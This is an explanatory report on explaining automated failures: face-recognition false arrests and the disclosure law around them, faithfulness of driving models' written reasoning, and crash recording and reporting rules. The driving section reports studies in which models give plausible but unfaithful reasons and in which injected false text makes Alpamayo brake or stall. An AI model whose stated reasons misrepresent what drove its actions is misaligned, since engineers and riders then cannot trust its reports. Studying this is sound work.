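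Most of that information is about the search. An edited image might show that the analyst had changed the suspect's face before searching, and a list of candidates might include five other men with almost the same score. Arteaga's score would have meant little without the rate at which photos of different people score that high. An expert might also want to test the software, but a lawyer could use the rest of the information without anyone interpreting the network.

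The prosecution can disclose only what the police have kept. *Surveillance of NYCHA Residents, Facial Recognition False Arrest, Karen Read Trial Evidence*, by New York defence lawyers writing as digitalforensicslas, describes a case in which the police's face recognition unit found no possible match and the Intelligence Bureau then found one. The two searches may have used different galleries or thresholds, and the difference might have helped the defence. But officers do not have to document a search that finds no match, and the Intelligence Bureau does not keep even the first eight candidates.

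The date of the gallery photograph can also matter. The Columbus Free Press reports that Detroit police identified Porcha Woodruff from an eight-year-old booking photograph, although they had access to her current driving licence photograph. Woodruff was visibly pregnant when they arrested her, unlike the woman they were looking for. The two dated photographs and a description of the suspect would have given her lawyer a better argument than a map of the pixels that produced the match score.

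### What European data protection law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring an explanation of the match itself. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. When an organisation makes such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The shop or company that decides how to use the data must provide this information, even if it bought the system from someone else.

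In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

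This advice is easier to follow for credit than for faces. A credit applicant can use the information that a higher income would have changed the result, but telling a shopper the same about a different nose doesn't help her. It might be more useful to tell her that her image scored 0.82 against a threshold of 0.75 because the camera caught her from the side, and that a frontal image scores 0.60. The shop could find this out by repeating the comparison with another frame. The score alone would probably not satisfy the Court's test, and the network's weights certainly would not.

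A shop can avoid the duty to explain the system's logic by having a guard check each alert, since the decision is then arguably not based solely on automated processing. The Court limited this argument for credit scores in the SCHUFA case of 2023 (C-634/21), holding that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an alert may be an automated decision if the guard stops everyone the system flags. But a guard who rejects most alerts is exercising judgment. Although this protects many shoppers, those he still wrongly stops may have no right to an explanation of the logic.

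Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a machine made the decision. After a false match, the camera image and the score are the shopper's data, but the watchlist photograph shows somebody else, and the shop may withhold it to protect that person's rights. She might therefore receive the score but not the photograph, which would show at a glance that she is not the person on the list.

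Police investigations fall under a separate directive, 2016/680. It also restricts fully automated decisions, but its right of access does not mention the logic involved in such decisions, and countries may limit access to protect an investigation. A misidentified suspect can therefore have a weaker right to an explanation than a misidentified shopper.

The Court came closest to treating opacity itself as a violation in case C-817/19, decided in 2022. The case concerned an EU law on screening air passengers' records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own criteria without human review. It reasoned that opaque AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. Passengers might then lose their right to an effective remedy in court, particularly if they wanted to argue that the result was discriminatory.

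This reasoning does not amount to a ban on face recognition. The passenger law required criteria fixed in advance, and most face recognition networks do not change while in use. The reasoning is stronger for some complaints than for others. A passenger whom a program marks as a likely smuggler cannot easily disprove the prediction, and needs to know what it is based on. Someone whom a network confuses with a known thief can prove who she is with a passport. But if she suspects that the system confuses people of her ethnicity more often than other people, the passport will not help her show it.

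### The AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. This includes a shop's watchlist and a police search of recorded video, but not unlocking one's own phone.

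Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for the police and border authorities where applying it would be disproportionate. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign trained people to oversee it, to keep its logs and, with exceptions for police work, to inform people that they are subject to it. The article also forbids the police to make a legally harmful decision about someone based solely on a search of recorded images.

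The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which requires the deployer to give an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if the decision was not based solely on automated processing, as long as the deployer acted on the basis of the output and the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. An arrest would presumably qualify, but a short conversation with a guard might not.

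A police force could comply with Article 86 by telling a suspect that the system had listed her third among ten candidates, that two officers had chosen her photograph, and that a witness had then identified her. This would tell her whom to question but would not explain the network. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says an explanation under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively (BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026)). By that standard, the suspect would also need the photographs, to point out the differences, and the time of the crime, to offer an alibi. AlgoSoc notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law provides no right to an explanation, so a shopper with a claim under the GDPR would have to use that first.

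Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review confirms that the delay extends to law enforcement. Articles 14 and 26 are in the chapter on high-risk systems, so the delay covers them too.

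It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The article is in a later chapter, on remedies, and has no start date of its own. If the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, the right to an explanation began on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 refers to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify them are in the delayed chapter, so a deployer can argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. Until a court decides, a misidentified person would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

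Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, restricts live face recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. It also prohibits any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, so an officer in the EU may not arrest a passer-by just because a live camera flagged him. The Act's equivalent rule for searches of recorded video, the kind that led to the arrests of Osorio and Dillon, does not apply until December 2027.

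### What shops must tell their customers

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first major case on face recognition in shops against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. It alleged that the company had used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without testing its accuracy or properly training staff, and that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Employees allegedly followed customers, told them to leave or searched them, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years.

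The order also sets conditions for any later use of face recognition. Rite Aid would have to tell people when it added them to a watchlist and when it acted against them because of a match, and it would have to investigate complaints and answer them in writing. Notice of an action is far more useful to a misidentified shopper than a sign at the door, because a woman whom a guard asks to leave may never connect the request with the sign. The written answer would have to address her complaint, which a score alone would not do, but it need not explain the network. The order does not bind other companies, though they can treat it as a warning.

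Complaints also help a business learn how well its system works. In the Killinger case, Peppermill's security director put the false positive rate at about 10%, while a former guard swore under oath that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false. He described as many as a dozen a day with a similarity score of 100%, some for people who looked nothing alike. The director and the guard may have been counting different things, and the guard's figure rests on memory. If the casino had recorded the outcome of every alert, it could have calculated the rate.

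The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have told the court that different algorithms can give very different similarity scores. Biometric Update objects that this is true only of relatively inaccurate algorithms. Grother's comparison of two photographs of John Lennon supports both sides, since only the two older algorithms failed to match them. The casino has not publicly identified its supplier, so outsiders cannot tell whether its system is one of the relatively inaccurate ones.

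British and Australian regulators have focused on whether a shop may scan its customers at all. In March 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, closed an investigation of Facewatch, a company that runs watchlists for shops. It accepted crime prevention as a legitimate purpose after Facewatch agreed to changes such as focusing on repeat or serious offenders. Shoppers still have the right to request their personal data and to object to its use under the British version of the GDPR.

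Australia's Privacy Commissioner took a stricter view of Bunnings, a hardware chain that had scanned customers in more than 60 stores. In November 2024, she found that it had collected sensitive information without consent and had not properly informed people. A tribunal partly reversed her decision in February 2026. It accepted that Bunnings could scan faces without consent to combat serious crime and violence, but upheld criticism of its notices. In September 2025, the Commissioner also ruled against the retailer Kmart, which had used face recognition against refund fraud. Both retailers had to justify scanning thousands of people who matched nobody, but neither case turned to why the system had matched a particular person.

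### The rules for police in England and Wales

British police use face recognition under a mixture of common-law powers and data protection, human rights and equality law. The leading case is Bridges (2020), in which the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also never satisfied itself that the software did not discriminate by race or sex. The software's supplier had declined, for commercial reasons, to release details of the training data. The judges found this understandable, but said the police still had their own duty to check for discrimination.

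As a public authority, a police force has a duty that arises before anyone is misidentified. It can meet this duty by testing how often the system falsely matches people from different groups. The model's weights would not help with this, and neither would the scores of individual suspects. Buyers of an opaque model can run these tests without knowing the supplier's secrets if they have enough suitable images.

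The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces in its national guidance to publish their policies on live face recognition and announce deployments. After an alert, an officer must decide whether to approach the person. The guidance therefore treats a match the same way American police policies do, but requires more public notice beforehand. In December 2025, the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework to replace the current mix of rules.

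### When the cause of the error matters

The duties differ in how much of the technology anyone has to explain. The last two columns of the table give a practical reading of each duty, though a court might not always agree with it.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What they must provide | Is a similarity score enough? | Are the network's inner workings needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause, US | Officer to the judge issuing a warrant | Evidence beyond the match and an honest account of the search | No | No |
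| Disclosure, State v. Arteaga | Prosecution to defendant | Details of the search and the system's reliability | No, it needs error rates | Usually not |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Shop to a person subject to an automated decision | How it used her data to reach the result | No | Only in an intelligible form |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Deployer to the person identified | Separate checks by two people | No | No |
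| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | The system's role and the decision's main elements | No | No |
| Rite Aid order | Company to customer | Notice of action and a written answer to complaints | No | No |
| Equality duty, Bridges | Police force to the public | Checks for discrimination | No | Not if tests are adequate |

It is reasonable to ask for so little about the cause of the error. The four American plaintiffs could show that the algorithm was wrong without knowing why it had selected them, and they can sue over the lack of probable cause without proving what happened inside the network. A diagnosis might have taken months, but checking the alibis of Osorio and Lipps before their arrests could have spared them jail.

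The cause matters more when the error is likely to recur. A shopper who resembles someone on a watchlist may set off an alert on every visit, and in every shop that shares the list. An apology and a receipt showing she was in another town settle only the first incident. To prevent another, the shop has to find out whether the watchlist photograph is blurred, the threshold is too low or the two women look alike. It could then replace the photograph, raise the threshold or remove the entry. None of the notices or complaint procedures above guarantees that the shop will do this, although a written answer would at least record the problem.

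A defendant without an alibi is in a harder position than Dillon, who could prove that he had been at work. A man who was asleep at home alone has no such proof, so his lawyer must challenge the match itself, using the original image, the error rate at that match score and the other candidates the system returned. If the police corroborate the match only with a witness who picks out the same face, whether he goes to prison may depend on the reliability of an opaque system.

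## Does a driving system's own explanation say why it acted?

A face recognition system returns a score without a reason. Some driving models now produce both a path for the car and a reason for it, such as "slowing for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". An engineer could read the cause of a failure in a log of these explanations, but only if they report what actually produced the path. A model learns to write explanations from examples, just as it learns to steer, and it can learn to write plausible ones that are false.

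### From separate modules to one network

When a car with separate modules fails to brake for a pedestrian, an investigator can trace the failure through what each module passed to the next, such as lists of detected objects. An end-to-end model replaces these modules with jointly trained networks that turn camera images directly into the car's motion. The industry is increasingly adopting this design, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), in which the chip maker Nvidia presents one such model. Engineers no longer have to write the interfaces between modules by hand, and they can train the whole system at once. But the investigator can no longer read the lists those interfaces carried, and the network's intermediate numbers have no labels such as "pedestrian, 12 m ahead".

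Developers can train an end-to-end network to output a list of objects as well as a path. This list is weaker evidence of why the car acted than the list in a modular system, where the planner has little else to work from. An end-to-end network may list a pedestrian but calculate the path from other features of the image. Similarly, a written explanation may give a reason that the network didn't use to calculate the path.

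### From commentary to reasoning

BDD-X, a dataset that Kim and colleagues published in 2018, contains a small set of human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour. A model trained on such data learns what an onlooker would write about a manoeuvre. In 2023 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving but did not control the car. LINGO-2, presented in 2024, both commented on driving and controlled the car.

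Many recent driving systems are vision-language-action models. These are language models that can process images and have been extended to output a path, often after a passage of written reasoning. The path does not always depend on that passage. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs that derive the text and the path separately from the same visual features, so the text cannot cause the path.

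In Alpamayo-R1 the text can influence the path. The model works in three steps:

1. It takes in two seconds of images from two front cameras, a record of the car's own movement and, optionally, a navigation instruction.
2. A language model generates about 40 tokens of reasoning, for example that the car should move to the right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A second network starts from random numbers and refines them into an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. A formula converts these into a path. This network uses the language model's internal values for both the images and the text, so it can follow the text, the images or a mixture of the two.

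Training also has three stages. Nvidia first taught the language model to predict paths from recorded driving. It then trained the model on 700,000 video segments with written reasons for the car's actions. To write a reason, an annotator watches two seconds of video and notes what might influence the driver. The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the car did, and explains it using only the causes already noted. This prevents an annotator from saying that a car braked for a pedestrian who had not yet appeared. Language models such as GPT-5 produced most of the reasons in a similar way, and people labelled or checked about a tenth.

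In the final stage, the model generates several answers for each scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Another AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the annotated reason. Simple rules add a point if the manoeuvre described in the text matches the path, and a third score is higher for safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's.

The annotators inferred the drivers' reasons from their actions, without asking them. The model therefore learns to give the reason an informed observer would give. That reason may be correct even if it doesn't describe the model's own computation.

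### Does producing a reason improve the driving?

Nvidia compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same video segments to output only a path. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of Alpamayo-R1's six predicted paths was on average 0.87 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 m for the path-only version. In 75 demanding simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% and the path-only version in 17%. Alpamayo-R1 had close encounters with other road users in 3% of scenes, compared with 4% for the path-only version, a difference well within the margin of error. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites another success, a 2025 model by Renz and colleagues. That model generates a commentary on what to do and why before it acts, and it achieved the best results at the time on two simulated driving benchmarks.

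These results suggest that learning to write reasons helps a model drive, but they do not show that the model acts on those reasons. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) explains that a driving score cannot separate the effect of the stated reasoning from the effect of other things the network learned at the same time. For example, a model trained to write about pedestrians may drive better simply because it has become better at recognising them.

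*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare, on 200 samples, versions of the driving model Alpamayo from before and after its final training stage. The later version's paths were often better even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

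Readable reasoning also takes time, accounting for 70 of the 99 milliseconds that Alpamayo-R1 needs for each path. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes driving models that move some or all of their reasoning from text into hidden numerical states. If these models drive equally well and respond faster, developers who care mainly about performance will have little reason to keep the text, and investigators will no longer have even an unreliable account of why the system acted.

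### Does the path follow the words?

Let x stand for the images and other inputs, c for the text and a for the path. The model draws a text from the distribution p(c | x) and then a path from p(a | c, x). If the text made no difference to the path, p(a | c, x) would equal p(a | x) for every possible text. If the path depended on the inputs only through the text, p(a | c, x) would equal p(a | c).

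Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness resembles the second case. Under this definition, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" must produce a right turn, whatever the images show. Practical driving models are unlikely to meet this standard, because a sentence of 40 tokens cannot specify 64 exact points on a road. It is more useful to measure how much the text affects the driving, by changing c while keeping x the same.

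In an earlier experiment, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song and colleagues instead changed the training, comparing driving models trained with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning lowered the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out information about the car's motion and route lowered them a great deal. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. But the experiment compares separately trained models, so it cannot show whether a particular model uses the reasoning it writes.

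Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly in four models. They let each model write its reasoning for a scene, edited the text, and had the model compute a new path from the same images and the edited text. They measured the average distance between the old and new paths. Any change in wording can move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For example, if a contradictory text moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, they attribute 0.6 m to the change in meaning.

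The table gives the results in metres after this subtraction. "Rewritten" means the text now called for a different manoeuvre, such as moving right instead of left. "Negated" means a fixed phrase denied the original decision. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the camera images. ORION was tested on scenes from a different dataset than the others.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
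|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than reversing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, responded to the meaning, but even rewriting the decision had only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text changed almost nothing, apparently because the images alone were enough to produce nearly the same path. False text could still pull the car off course.

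The comparison with blank cameras makes the text look weak, since any driver would do badly without sight. A small effect from changing the text can also be a sign of good driving. If a truck blocks the left side of the lane and someone changes the text to "move left", a safe model should ignore it. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that never uses its text from one that checks the text against the road. Such checking does not explain the results for ORION and AutoVLA well, though, because deleting their text moved the path more than contradicting it did.

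Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran a similar test at Uber with a simulated car. They took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This text shortened the planned distance in 82% of steps, by 0.44 m on average. But the same words in random order had almost the same effect (81% of steps, 0.43 m), and repeating the word "depicts" had a stronger one (90%, 0.85 m). ORION was reacting to patterns in the text unrelated to the words' meaning.

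In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, the text can control the car. When the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead, although the road was empty, Alpamayo braked and after 5.9 seconds had travelled 20 m less than in an undisturbed run. On another route, it got stuck in all four attempts while its text described obstacles that did not exist, but it finished every time when its text was an instruction to accelerate. However, the simulator's images differ from those Alpamayo learned from, which probably made it rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

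The same models responded to meaning in both experiments, but the strength of Alpamayo-1.5's response differed, probably because an empty road in an unfamiliar simulator provides little visual information to counteract the text. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the effects were three to five times weaker on the older Alpamayo-R1. They attribute this difference to the newer version's additional reinforcement learning, but they also report that it has a stronger language model and more training data, so the cause remains uncertain.

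### Agreement is not enough

A simpler check is to see whether the text and the path agree, without changing either. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, this happened in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. Yet rewriting AutoVLA's text affected its path less than rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's text affected its own. AutoVLA's text and path may agree because both depend on the same images, not because the text determines the path.

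The result for Alpamayo-1.5 may also look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, but Alpamayo's texts often describe small moves within a lane. On a road that bends left, a car that moves slightly right to pass a truck can still end up on the left.

In another test, the researchers took objects that the models had cited as reasons and edited them out of the camera images. The new texts no longer mentioned the missing objects, but the new paths did not always match the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, while the path stayed about the same. The researchers do not report how often this happened. *Seeing Is Not Steering* also cites a study of Alpamayo-R1 in which slight changes to the images altered the car's actions, in some cases enough to cause a collision, while the stated reasons stayed the same.

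Even text that a system uses to steer the car may cite the wrong cause. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching a green light, with a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk and a van parked at the side. The light is the reason to drive on, the pedestrian would matter only if they stepped out, and the van is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences, mostly yes-or-no. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The models that answered best did not systematically produce better paths for altered scenes, although with so few models only a strong relationship would have been detectable, and the reference paths are synthetic. Still, a model's correct answers about causes are not evidence that it will act on them.

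### Training the words to match the action

Developers can reward a model for acting as its text describes. Nvidia's experiments with Alpamayo-R1 show that without this reward, training can improve a model's stated reasons while making it follow them less. Before the final training stage, agreement between the model's text and its path scored 0.62 out of 1. When Nvidia rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85 and also brought the paths closer to the human drivers'.

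Foutter and colleagues extended this idea by checking more than the final action. Their critic model, Pinocchio, checks whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both. They used the results of these checks as a reward to train another driving model. The share of its answers that passed every check rose from 27.7% to 61.4%, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for its path. Its paths were about 4% less accurate than that version's. Google's Gemini model evaluated the answers and had also labelled Pinocchio's training examples, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

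They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 recorded scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded appropriately for that reason in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference is too small to show that training for consistency makes a car safer. All the models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a text fully consistent with the path can still be unfaithful, because the network may compute the path without using the text. Rewarding agreement between the two cannot rule this out, because a model can earn the reward by changing its path to fit the text or by changing its text to fit a path it would have chosen anyway.

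An engineer can still use the text to decide where to look for the fault. If it mentions a cyclist and the car accelerates towards him, the network probably had information about the cyclist but did not use it properly. If the text omits the cyclist, a perception failure is a reasonable first guess. In either case, she should check by changing the images or the text and running the model again.

### What explanations do for riders

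A rider usually cannot run such tests and has no reason to. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), 232 people watched videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions in speech and on a display. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions, with identical, correct driving in all three. In one version, the car correctly announced that it was braking for a pedestrian. In another, it announced that it was braking for a cyclist, so the stated reason was wrong. In the third, it announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist, so the stated action was wrong as well. The first three rows of the table show average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

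| Response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving even though the driving had not changed. This reaction is sensible if people assume that the words reflect what the car has detected, though Kaufman and colleagues find it surprising. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make a more dangerous error next time. The assumption is less reliable for a model such as ORION, whose words have little to do with its path. A rider could then lose confidence in a car that drives well or, worse, gain confidence in one that drives badly.

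People were also less satisfied and less confident when the announced action, if carried out, would have caused a crash than when it would have caused only a wrong turn. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which covers the same experiment, reports that participants, when asked, said the accuracy of both the action and the reason had influenced whether they would rely on the car.

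The participants were on average 24 years old, about three-quarters were women, and none was in a moving car. Every version of the study included an explanation, so it shows that wrong explanations do harm but not that correct ones are better than none. It also didn't test explanations that describe the road accurately but misstate why the network acted. Participants could see that the explanation had called a pedestrian a cyclist, but nobody watching could have seen whether the pedestrian made the car brake.

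Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Koo and colleagues, in which drivers received messages about how the car was acting, why it was acting that way, or both. They drove most safely with both kinds of message but preferred to hear only why. Drivers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to what keeps them safe. Their comfort can also be a poor guide, because a reassuring message may encourage them to rely on a car that is driving badly.

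### When "stopping for a pedestrian" is enough

A robotaxi rider who feels the car brake wants to know whether the stop is intentional and whether she needs to do anything. The message "Stopping for a pedestrian" answers both questions if the car is stopping and a pedestrian is in its way. The company can check those two facts against the brakes and the camera images without analyzing the network. A longer account of what the model computed would come too late to help her, and she could not verify it.

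The same sentence can mislead an engineer. Suppose the network has learned to brake for the dark stripe of a shadow across the road, and a pedestrian is casting one. The rider has still learned something true and useful about the scene, but an engineer who took the pedestrian to be the cause would expect the car to stop for the next pedestrian too, even on a cloudy day. To find out which one the network brakes for, she could remove first the pedestrian and then the shadow from the images, much as *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* removes obstacles from a simulated track.

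The short statement stops being useful to the rider once she has reason to doubt it. If the display reads "stopping for a pedestrian" on an empty road, or the car hits the person it has just announced, she needs to know what went wrong before she can decide whether to ride again, and another sentence from the same model would not be enough.

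## What must be recorded and disclosed when an automated car fails?

When an automated car hits someone, the best evidence of why is usually in the car or on the company's servers, and little of it reaches the public. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required written report five days later. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the agency opened an investigation the day it received the report.

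In March the NTSB, which had video from the car and a school camera, published a slightly different account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

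Neither account gives the time the car first detected the girl, the path it predicted she would take, or the time it decided to brake. An engineer would need all three to work out whether the car could have avoided her. The NTSB may publish them in its final report, but so far the girl's family knows only what has been made public about the car's decisions.

### What the car stores

Most new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data when a crash triggers it, including the car's speed, the use of the brake and accelerator, and whether the air bags fired. US rules do not require an EDR, but they specify what it must record if a manufacturer installs one. The traditional requirement covers the five seconds before a crash, with two speed readings per second. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that extends this to 20 seconds with ten readings per second, which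 would help investigators see more precisely when the car braked, but not why it did.

The second kind of recorder is the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, requires one. It stores a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a serious fault. An invented log might read:

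| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System on |
| 14:31:05 | Request for driver to take over |
| 14:31:09 | Emergency manoeuvre begins |
| 14:31:10 | Collision |

A court could use this log to establish that the system was driving and that the driver had five seconds' warning, but not why the system gave no earlier warning. Such a log adds even less when a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, because it is already clear who was driving.

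Neither recorder has to keep the camera images, the list of detected objects, the planned path or the network's internal numbers. A law would not need to require the internal numbers, because engineers can recompute them from the sensor data and the exact version of the software. If the network carries information over from earlier images, the recording must start early enough to reconstruct that information. Suppose eight cameras each produce ten 2-megabyte images a second. Twenty seconds of images would take up 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, so storage is a weak reason for leaving sensor data out of the legal minimum. Outsiders would still need the company's software to rerun the network on such a recording.

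### How logs explained the Uber crash

The investigation of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best public example of how fuller logs can help explain a failure. An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before it. Investigators used the logs to reconstruct what happened in between.

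| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as a new object and did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. According to an NTSB document quoted by NBC Boston, the system could classify an object as a pedestrian only if the object was near a crosswalk. Even after the software detected the emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

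These diagnoses are useful because each points to a repair. They concern choices engineers made in the software around the learned model, and the logs do not show why the model could not settle on one classification. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported. This was Uber's own claim about a crash it already knew in detail. The crash also had human causes. The safety driver was watching a video, and less than five months earlier Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each vehicle to one.

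The reconstruction was possible because Uber's system had separate stages that passed readable classifications and predicted paths to one another. It might not have been possible from the logs of an end-to-end network.

### What companies must report to NHTSA

The main US reporting duty comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report a crash if an automated driving system, or a driver assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

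A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag fired, or any vehicle involved hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing and the company's car had an automated driving system. The company must include less serious crashes involving such systems in a report due in the middle of the following month, generally when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if its car hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved.

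The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the 2025 version significantly eased some earlier duties. For example, a crash no longer has to be reported just because a car with driver assistance needs a tow.

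The order requires a company to describe a crash but not to explain what caused it. NHTSA uses the reports to find crashes that deserve a closer look, and it can then demand more information, as it did when it asked Waymo for the cause of each school bus incident. The order covers only crashes, so it does not require a company to report a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. This helps explain why NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the news.

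NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. It reasons that information of this kind is already widely available from the police and in public databases. A company may ask it to keep only three items confidential:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was operating within its stated conditions
- the narrative, which is the company's written account of the crash.

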